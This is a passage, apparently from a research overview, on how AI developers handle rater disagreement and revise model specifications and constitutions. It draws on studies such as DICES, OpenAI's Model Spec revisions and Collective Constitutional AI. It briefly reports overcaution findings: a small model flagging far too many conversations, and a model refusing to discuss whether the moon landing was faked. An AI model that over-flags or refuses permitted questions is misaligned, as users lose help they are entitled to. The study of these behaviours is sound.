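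The smaller part of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset from earlier sections, was designed for this. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed to recruit equal numbers of US raters from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups couldn't come from seeing different material. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

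Which group agreed most internally depended on the measure of agreement. Latine raters scored highest on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, not as causes of anyone's opinion.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted a set of simple rules to the majority verdict in each group of DICES raters and compared the rules. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values. But when individual raters objected to the chatbot changing the subject, they described the problem as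 an ambiguous policy. The policy is no clearer when age groups disagree about it, so its wording still needs testing.

Another of their examples may be partly about facts. Raters with a college education objected to a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough, which could count as medical advice, while those with less education accepted it. The two groups may have expected the advice to have different consequences. The analysis also appears to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so careless ratings may have affected some of the rules.

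### How much group membership explains

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measured group effects in eight safety datasets. The researchers started with a statistical model in which each rating depends on the item, the rater's general strictness and chance. They then added either demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey. For each addition, they calculated how much of the variation in strictness between raters it explained.

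| Dataset | What people judged | Demographics | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of text | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Average of all eight | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

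Most of the effects were statistically significant, but they were small. On average, about 95% of the differences in strictness remained after accounting for either kind of group. Someone's country or age group is therefore a poor guide to how strict they will be.

These percentages could also miss some value differences, because they describe only general strictness. If one group is stricter about insults to religion and more lenient about drugs, the two differences may cancel out. *PluriHarms* (2026) looked for effects that depend on the topic and found small ones. For example, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation affected how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

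*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found that political differences varied by topic when people labelled posts about a US election. It measured the link between a rater's ideology and their label using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value was 0.27 for "speculation", 0.17 for "hate speech" and 0.06 for "conspiracy". A team that looks only at overall agreement would miss the link for "speculation", but even a value of 0.27 leaves plenty of disagreement among people with the same ideology.

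Small average effects can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasised survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. In D3, for example, none of eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition.

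Some of these splits may be due to chance, because the study counted any group with at least three raters. Suppose 40% of people in every group would call a comment unsafe, and 12 of 30 raters in one group do so. Three raters from another group will produce at least two "unsafe" votes 35% of the time, which is enough to make the comment culturally sensitive by the study's formula. With a stricter threshold, the overall rate of culturally sensitive comments fell from about 10% to 3%. A team should therefore collect more ratings from the group that appears to dissent before treating such an item as a value dispute.

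A team shouldn't ask a model to supply each group's ratings. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models, and none reliably predicted the verdicts of all four groups. Trained models were somewhat better at picking out items that might divide people, which could help a team decide where to spend its rating budget.

### Values within a country

A larger international survey shows why nationality is a weak proxy. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had written or selected two of the replies to express opposite values and a third to balance them. If the request came from someone grieving a loss, one reply might offer religious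 comfort and another a secular message about healing taking time.

In every country, a substantial share of people held each of the four combinations of traditional or secular and survival or self-expression values. Two raters from the same country can easily differ more than the average raters of two countries do. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral values predicted their safety judgments better than demographics did. A team that suspects a value dispute should ask raters about the value in question instead of guessing it from their background.

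The survey also showed that a team can miss a value dispute if the replies it shows raters all express similar values. When the researchers drew four replies from one of 21 language models in the usual way, the set included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. When they asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Raters who compare four versions of the same secular message can't show that they wanted a religious one. When a team tests a dispute, it should therefore include a reply that expresses the objector's view.

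A rater can prefer one reply to another without having a view about the rule, though. She may want religious comfort for herself and be happy for the chatbot to give other users a secular answer. She and a rater with the opposite preference disagree about a rule only if each thinks the chatbot should give everyone the kind of reply they prefer.

### When a factual dispute looks moral

People often state factual beliefs as if they were principles. In the medical case, one rater might say that the chatbot has to protect people, while another says that adults have a right to information. The first may believe that many users would take too much ibuprofen. The second may believe that almost nobody would, and that people who get a refusal will turn to worse advice elsewhere. Both might accept the same rule if they agreed on what would happen.

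Discussion won't necessarily reveal that a disagreement is about expected outcomes rather than values, because there may be no good evidence to share. Psychiatrist A in the mental-health study said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. Two experts who care equally about preventing deaths could disagree for years about a safety message because they expect different outcomes. Context, clearer wording and discussion would not resolve their dispute, because they would still lack the data to settle it.

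A team can get around the missing evidence by asking each rater to suppose that the facts are known:

- To the rater who wants a refusal: "Suppose these answers caused no extra overdoses. Should the model still refuse?"
- To the rater who wants an answer: "Suppose one in every thousand answers led to a hospital visit. Should the model still answer?"

If the first rater would drop the refusal, the objection depends on a prediction, and the team should look for evidence about overdoses. If the rater would keep it, perhaps because they think a company shouldn't act as a doctor without a doctor's accountability, the objection is at least partly about values.

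Answers to the second question can also show how much of each kind of disagreement there is. Two raters might both accept one hospital visit per 100,000 answers and both reject one per 100, in which case they agree more than their slogans suggest. If one would accept at most one in 50,000 and the other at most one in 1,000, they differ in how they weigh access against harm. But they would choose different policies only if the true rate lies between those two limits.

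Answers to imagined cases are less reliable than answers to real ones, and some raters won't accept the supposition. A rater may also accept that overdoses would be rare, then give a new factual reason for refusing the request. The team can ask again, supposing that the new reason doesn't apply either. If the rater's reasons keep changing but the conclusion doesn't, the facts probably aren't what the rater cares about most.

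## Revising the written rules

Suppose the people who wrote the medical rule, "Refer every question about combining medicines to a doctor," confirm that they were thinking only of prescription drugs. Nobody disagrees about values, so only the wording needs to change. A careless edit could lead to worse answers in cases that the old wording handled well.

### A revision in six steps

1. Collect the cases. The editor gathers the flagged replies and a sample of unflagged replies under the same rule, because new wording can change both. She sets half of each group aside and doesn't look at them while drafting.
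2. Ask the authors what they intended. Each author separately decides what the model should do in each case, before seeing any new wording. If their verdicts differ, the editor passes the case to the decision-maker.
3. Draft the smallest change that produces the verdicts the authors want.
4. Judge the old and new cases again, including the half set aside.
5. Look for conflicts with other rules.
6. Record the change and the reason for it.

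In this constructed example, the editor's first draft is "Refer questions about combining prescription medicines to a doctor. Answer questions about over-the-counter medicines from the package information."

| User's question | Authors want | Old rule | First draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol with ibuprofen | Answer | Refer | Answer | Answer |
| Two prescribed blood-pressure drugs | Refer | Refer | Refer | Refer |
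| Ibuprofen with warfarin, a prescribed blood thinner | Refer | Refer | Unclear | Refer |
| Paracetamol with ibuprofen, for a user with kidney disease | Refer | Refer | Answer | Refer |

The first draft fixes the flagged case but gives the wrong result in two cases that the old rule handled correctly. The final rule reads, "Refer a question about combining medicines to a doctor if any of them needs a prescription or the user mentions a serious illness. Answer other such questions from the package information." If another rule forbids discussing medicines with children, the second sentence contradicts it, so one of them needs an exception.

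Finding no unwanted changes in old cases is only moderately reassuring. If the editor rechecks 100 randomly chosen cases and finds none, the new wording could still cause unwanted changes in up to 3% of such cases. At a 3% rate, a sample of 100 would show no unwanted changes about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The record of a change should include the old and new wording, the cases that prompted the change, the rule authors' verdicts and the name of whoever approved it. Legislatures leave documents that help courts interpret unclear laws, but Constitutional AI has no equivalent, as He and colleagues point out. Without such a record, the next editor has to ask the rule authors again, and they may have left.

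### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

The procedure above starts with flags, but a developer can also look for objections. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to compare the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English.

Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 requests where people might reasonably want different behaviour, with four replies to each. GPT-4o wrote one reply, and OpenAI generated the other three to reflect a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices, scored ready-made grading criteria and wrote some of their own.

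OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same replies according to the written rules. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, a random ranking would agree 50% of the time, and a typical participant ordered about five of the six pairs the same way as the ranker.

Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals:

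| | Automated route | Human-led route |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | A reasoning model looks for patterns in the disagreements and proposes new wording. | A researcher reads the preferences as a whole and proposes changes. |
| Test | The ranker applies the new wording. Proposals survive if its rankings move closer to the participants'. | A reasoning model checks whether participants' written reasons support the idea behind the change, oppose it or don't address it. |
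| Strength | It can handle many more participants. | It caught subtler points, such as the value people would place on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent. |
| Weakness | It depends on how the ranker interprets the rules. | It takes too much human work to scale up. |

For the automated route, OpenAI tried giving the drafting model conversations in large batches and one at a time. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

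OpenAI then sorted the proposals into clarifications, which bring the wording into line with a principle already in the Model Spec, and changes of principle, which would require behaviour that the existing principles don't support. Changes to rules with more authority were less likely to pass internal review.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It added several improvements based on the survey to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

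Reviewers also considered risks that the survey couldn't show, because participants judged individual replies without weighing such risks. A permissive rule might enable large-scale manipulation, or depend on the model guessing a user's intentions correctly. OpenAI's examples are political persuasion targeted at many people, and erotica, which raises concerns about children's safety and emotional reliance on the model. These are sensible reasons not to treat a survey as a vote, but they also leave the company free to overrule the public on the topics where the two differ most.

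The ranker is the weakest part of the method. When its rankings differ from participants' rankings, the Model Spec may require something participants don't want, or the ranker may have misread the Spec. Only the first calls for a change of principle. OpenAI's internal reviewers knew what the rules were supposed to mean. They couldn't check hundreds of thousands of rankings, but they could have ranked the replies to perhaps 50 of the most disputed requests themselves to see how often the ranker was wrong.

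OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals. Someone who preferred a blunt reply to one request may not want a rule requiring bluntness everywhere. The company acknowledges this problem and adds that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate to the people it is meant to represent.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their documents now

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI lists four common reasons for updates: public feedback, problems noticed internally, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. If training teaches a model something that conflicts with the document, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the text.

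Recent revisions show how much of this work has little to do with unclear wording:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Added rules for agents that act on a user's behalf, separated the highest level of authority from the one below it, and used the survey results |
| October 2025 | Extended guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section on users' ties to other people |
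| December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clarified how to handle false premises, and removed guidance written for models that couldn't reason before answering |
| October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values and retired most detailed guidance on style |

The August revision shows why revised rules need to be checked for conflicts with other rules. It clarified how to treat false premises, but the search for contradictions described earlier found that a rule on false premises in that version conflicted with the rule on returning a translation without comment. The conflict may be older than the revision, but checking the clarified rule against related rules could have exposed it.

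OpenAI has committed to being open about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior" in products such as ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company keeps the Model Spec in a public repository but doesn't publish a blog post about every update. Outsiders therefore often need to compare versions to find out what changed.

A short summary of a rule revision can omit an important change. OpenAI's announcement of its October 2026 Model Spec revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions revised guidance on side effects, meaning unintended consequences of a model's actions. It doesn't mention that the main rule on side effects moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. That change appears in the detailed change log, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI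 Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz disliked the move, though he reports that Claude Opus saw no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Anthropic also expects to keep revising its constitution. While writing the version it published in January 2026, it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Anthropic can settle a narrow medical question in a supplementary guideline, but the answer must fit the constitution, which takes priority.

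Developers have had to work out most of this for themselves. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs.

### Repairing definitions where models disagree

The detailed definitions that Berlin and Swanda tested came from a more mechanical form of revision. Their team merged a public description, a workbook of rulings for human reviewers and the instructions in a classification prompt. Where these disagreed, for example on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, the team debated the question and recorded a ruling. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines.

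They then looked for remaining gaps in a loop:

1. Models from different companies apply the definition to the same real conversations.
2. Where the models disagree, an AI system traces the dispute to a section of the definition and drafts a narrow edit.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit.
4. The models judge the same conversations again, to check that the edit settled the dispute without causing new ones.

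Most of the suggested edits were useful, but some contradicted earlier rulings or unrelated sections, so human review was important. A team copying the loop should add new conversations at the last step, because an edit written to settle ten disputes will probably settle those ten whether or not it helps elsewhere.

The 57-fold drop in disagreement mentioned earlier comes from a single comparison. When judging whether a user intended harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 with the long one. Berlin and Swanda made 18 such comparisons between Opus and three other capable models, covering both the user's intent and the content of the conversation. The median drop was about sixfold.

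They also compared three people with three models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing AI systems. All six used the long definitions.

| Category | Verdicts per 1,000 on which three people were not unanimous | Same figure for three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment, the gap is about two conversations. For non-violent crime, the human figure is 118 conversations against 33, but most of those 118 split verdicts may come from a single disagreement over piracy. About 100 requests resembled one for a free download of a copyrighted film. The definition explicitly covers piracy, but only one of four annotators flagged these requests. This explanation depends on that annotator having been among the three in the comparison.

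Berlin and Swanda think the other annotators followed their intuition that piracy isn't really a crime. In that case, some may have objected to the rule. They may also have thought piracy belonged under a different heading, since the researchers found that annotators often put a conversation in only one category when several applied. A brief interview would show whether the annotators needed training or had a complaint for the decision-maker.

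Even the long definitions left 191 disagreements between the three strongest models. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most came from real ambiguities, with each model relying on a different part of the same definition. More than 30 of the 191 involved role-play about real people, and more than 20 involved slurs in educational material. The definitions also included a setting for how cautious to be about flagging, but the models interpreted it differently.

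### Rewriting rules until readers agree

He and colleagues tried to automate revision further. For a given reply, they measured disagreement as

disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of readers who think the reply complies with the rule. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one of 12 readers dissents, it is about 0.41.

One remedy is to keep the rule's wording and tell the judge models how to interpret it. Researchers adapted 12 such instructions from legal practice. For example, a "narrow" reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, a "broad" reading follows the rule's purpose, and an "omitted case" reading does not extend the rule to situations it doesn't cover. Five judge models applied each instruction to the five rules they disagreed about most, using 5,000 real conversations.

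Judging without any instruction produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement for all five rules. Many instructions reduced disagreement on a rule about minimising unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Instructions can favour a narrow or a broad reading of a rule, and the two can lead to opposite verdicts. The editor should therefore choose the reading that matches the authors' verdicts, even if another produces more agreement.

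The other remedy rewrites the rule. One judge model followed each of the 12 instructions in turn, which simulated 12 readers. A smaller model then learned to write revisions that earned a high reward:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − disagreement) + 0.2 × similarity to the old wording

The researchers tested the revisions on the same 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of training. The table shortens the wording of the rules.

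| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
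| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most thought these revisions largely kept the original meaning. A simpler method, in which a model rewrote each rule after seeing three difficult conversations, failed that check. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour, apparently because the model had fitted the rule to an example.

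### When agreement hides a bad rewrite

A rewrite that sounds reasonable can do more harm than the song rule, which nobody would publish. He and colleagues concede that a rule can make judgments more consistent without matching its writers' intentions, and their own best results show how this can happen.

The original rule on torture requires a response that "discourages and opposes" it, while the revised rule requires only that the response not promote it. Readers could easily disagree about whether a pasta recipe meets the original rule, since it doesn't mention torture. Everyone can agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture, so the new wording removes a needless dispute. But it also changes how the model may answer a user who asks whether torture works. The original rule arguably requires the model to oppose torture, while the revised one allows it to summarise both sides neutrally.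 Three of the five revisions similarly replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something.

The 5,000 conversations were a random sample of ordinary use, so few of them can have involved torture. Much of the improvement could therefore come from irrelevant conversations that now pass automatically. The seven reviewers compared the wording of the two versions, which makes a change like this easy to miss. They would have been more likely to notice it if they had seen replies that got different verdicts under the two versions.

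An editor can guard against agreement on the wrong answer by measuring agreement and correctness separately. In this constructed example, the authors decided 100 cases before anyone drafted new wording:

| | Old rule | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on which all judges agree | 70 | 97 | 92 |
| Cases on which most judges match the authors | 80 | 66 | 91 |

Rewrite A scores highest on agreement but is worse than the rule it replaces. The 100 cases should include many near the boundary, such as the question about whether torture works, because almost any wording will do well on easy cases such as pasta recipes.

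People who had no part in writing the rule should also see some of the verdicts. The first version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 26 HarmBench requests that people had labelled as harassment, 17 of which asked for made-up defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had agreed on 23 of the 26. After several rounds of narrow edits, the share of harassment that the definition missed fell from 65% to 48%. Comparing verdicts from different models might never have revealed the problem, because the models could all have applied the exclusion in the same way.

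Detecting a value choice presented as a clarification requires a different check. The editor should list every case whose verdict changes under the draft and compare the new verdicts with what the rule's authors said before they saw it. If a change matches their earlier verdicts, it is a clarification. A change is one of principle, and needs the decision-maker's approval, if the authors intended the old result and have since changed their minds, if they never agreed on a result, or if the only evidence of their intention dates from after the complaints.

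This check can reopen old arguments. He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes agree on vague wording because each can read their preferred meaning into it. Making such a sentence precise means choosing one of those meanings, even if the editor only wanted to tidy the wording. Raters who objected to the old rule should see the changed cases too, since they are likely to notice a choice that the rule's writers take for granted.

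The October 2026 Model Spec prompted a dispute over such a label. OpenAI said it had retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz noted that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to have their own sections. OpenAI didn't remove them entirely, but he thinks it was a mistake to play them down and objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The new document lists care among its five values, which may cover some of the same ideas. OpenAI could have avoided part of the argument by publishing a few requests that the old and new versions treat differently, or by saying that it knew of none.

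### Detailed rules or broad principles

Most of these repairs make the text longer or more exact, for good reasons. OpenAI argues that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, because the model has only the current conversation to go on and usually lacks the user's full context. Specific rules also give people exact wording to dispute. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the choice of which requests to refuse would be left to the model, and nobody could point to the sentence they wanted changed.

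Detailed rules can also be harder to apply. People may not remember a 300-line definition while they work, which is one of Berlin and Swanda's explanations for their annotators' mistakes. Weak models also have trouble with detailed rules. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, Nano had flagged too much, often because it matched a harmful keyword and did not apply the exception that followed.

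Each new rule can also conflict with any existing rule. The 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted from the Model Spec form 81,810 possible pairs, and one more rule would add another 405. Most pairs contain unrelated rules, but someone has to find the related ones.

Rules can also become unnecessary. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the October 2026 reorganisation partly to the need for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also added a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

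This sounds closer to Anthropic's approach, but Mowshowitz thinks the two documents may have moved further apart. In his view, OpenAI still writes principles and rules for action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character. Commenting on an earlier version, he argued that a purely rule-based approach "seems doomed" once models become capable enough. That is a forecast, and OpenAI's document was never only a list of rules. The experiments on training fixes support one part of the case for principles, since models that learned the reasons for good behaviour did better in new situations than models that learned only from examples. An editor can get some of that benefit by writing the reason next to the rule.

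The choice also depends on who will interpret the text. Legal systems can use broad standards because courts, precedents and appeals limit how people apply them, as He and colleagues point out. A developer that reviews disputed cases every week and publishes its rulings can leave more to interpretation than one that trains a model on a judge's first reading. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution supplemented by case law, with short general principles and a growing body of rulings on difficult cases.

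A detailed rule makes sense when the same question keeps coming up, the rule writers agree on the answer, and a wrong or unpredictable reply could hurt someone. Questions about combining medicines meet all three conditions. Questions about how to comfort a grieving user probably don't, because the right reply depends so much on the person. A principle with a few worked examples will work better there than a list of approved phrases.

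Those examples need to be difficult. OpenAI says it prefers requests near an important boundary, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October revision have obvious answers. An example of a healthy adult asking about paracetamol would teach readers very little about the medical rule. If the adult had kidney disease, the example would show where the rule changes the answer.

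## Deciding what the model does when values stay in conflict

Some disputes, such as whether a chatbot should tell adults how to combine painkillers, may remain after every attempt to clarify the facts and wording. The model still has to respond when a user asks. If nobody chooses a policy, training on the raters' pooled preferences will produce one.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose raters compare three replies to the painkiller question. Reply A refers the user to a doctor, B answers with a warning, and C answers without one. Sixty percent of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

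Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. To calculate it, take the share of raters who prefer a reply to each alternative and add up the shares:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refer) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
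| B (answer with warning) | 0.4 | | 1.0 | **1.4** |
| C (answer without warning) | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. That may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But nobody chose this voting rule, and the result depends on things unrelated to anyone's values. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so a developer can reverse the policy by including C, even though no rater puts it first.

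The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who see every pair equally often. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the reward model's formula gives A the higher score.

Another reasonable training method can also produce a different winner from the same opinions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a reply, or a random mix of replies, that no alternative beats on average. Here it would choose A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40.

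Pooled comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by fifty points for each of the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 9.2 points, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

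Raters can also exploit the rule. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win.

A developer can detect some of these hidden votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of scores. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affected the verdicts. It doesn't show whether the cause is a value dispute or careless rating, so someone still has to look at the case. When the researchers judged replies by the bottom of their range, the share of jailbreak prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher fell from 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This may be sensible for dangerous requests, but it gives the most negative raters nearly a veto.

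### Five options for a contested case

| Option | In the medical case | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority sets a default | The head of health policy chooses referral. | Users and raters have no say. |
| A majority or a chosen jury decides | Raters vote 60 to 40 for referral over an answer with a warning. | The losing side gets nothing, and someone has to choose the voters. |
| Opposed groups agree on a rule | Both sides accept an answer with a warning. | There may be no such rule, or only a vague one. |
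| Users or regions choose within limits | Adults can turn on medicine information, but dose limits stay fixed. | People get different answers, and settings can't settle disputes about harm to others. |
| One answer presents several views | The reply explains the case for asking a doctor and the case for deciding alone. | The answer gets longer and may give weak views too much space. |

The last option works poorly for the medical case because the model takes a side whether it includes the disputed information or leaves it out.

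### A developer's rules and the public's rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared rules from a named authority with rules that two opposed groups accepted. Anthropic had written the "Standard" constitution for its Claude models. For the "Public" constitution, 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

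Software then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement with

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

and kept those that scored at least 0.723, which takes about 85% support in both groups. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one liked a statement, it would have about 69% support overall but score only 0.27.

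*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block a statement. The criticism holds for a minority spread across both groups, since a statement that a tenth of each group objected to would score 0.81 and pass.

The process did less to resolve conflicts. For example, He and colleagues point to one proposal that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out contradictions like this, but users will still ask about the subject, and the model then has to answer without a rule. Other conflicts remained, such as the one between being as helpful as possible and being safe. Huang and colleagues left the model to make those trade-offs, which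 they acknowledge need much more human input.

The researchers chose the cut-off so that both constitutions would contain 95 distinct ideas, which made the training comparison fairer. Their choice had little to do with how much consent a rule needs.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge and school maths, and human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. A small difference in harmlessness is hard to interpret because the paper labels the score inconsistently. The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence, while the Standard model refused to answer.

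The Public model's answers to political survey questions matched US opinion slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. People apparently wanted the chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their opinions.

The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its rules. The participants also voted on general statements without seeing example replies, and people who agree that a chatbot should be "unbiased" may disagree about what that means for a question about abortion.

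### Votes and juries

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested what happens when developers combine the same ratings differently. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings in five ways:

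| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Some of the gain may come from having more training data, since there were 5,475 individual ratings for 1,761 replies. But averaging, like majority voting, produces one rating per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average retains some of what the minority thought, which a majority vote discards.

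Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their experiment supports this conclusion for toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, but nobody asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the resulting models. Each method also produced one set of behaviours for everyone.

Whose ratings were used mattered less than how they were combined, but it still had an effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Raters within each group disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, so no group had a single view to represent.

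A developer can choose the voters openly. Xu and Jurgens describe Jury Learning, a 2022 system that predicts how individual raters would vote and lets its operator decide who sits on the jury. For the medical rule, a developer might give half the seats to people with chronic illnesses. The choice is easy to challenge because it is open, but the system only predicts how people would vote, and they may never have considered the case.

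### Answers that both sides can accept

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, looked for answers that satisfy people who disagree. They first ruled out any answer if another had more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, they chose the one with the most equal approval, which they call the point of "maximum equal approval".

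The study covered 20 contested US issues, such as gun control and immigration. Its 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue, read an AI answer and said whether they approved of it. On the scale below, 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
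| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Surprisingly, each side approved of the balanced answer only a little less than an answer that simply agreed with that side. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. These results are the best evidence here that a developer can sometimes avoid choosing a side.

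Some cases were harder than the average suggests. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Some participants complained of false balance, and one insisted that there were no "other perspectives to consider" on school vouchers. The study excluded purely factual disputes. Giving equal space to both sides on whether vaccines work would mislead people even if everyone approved.

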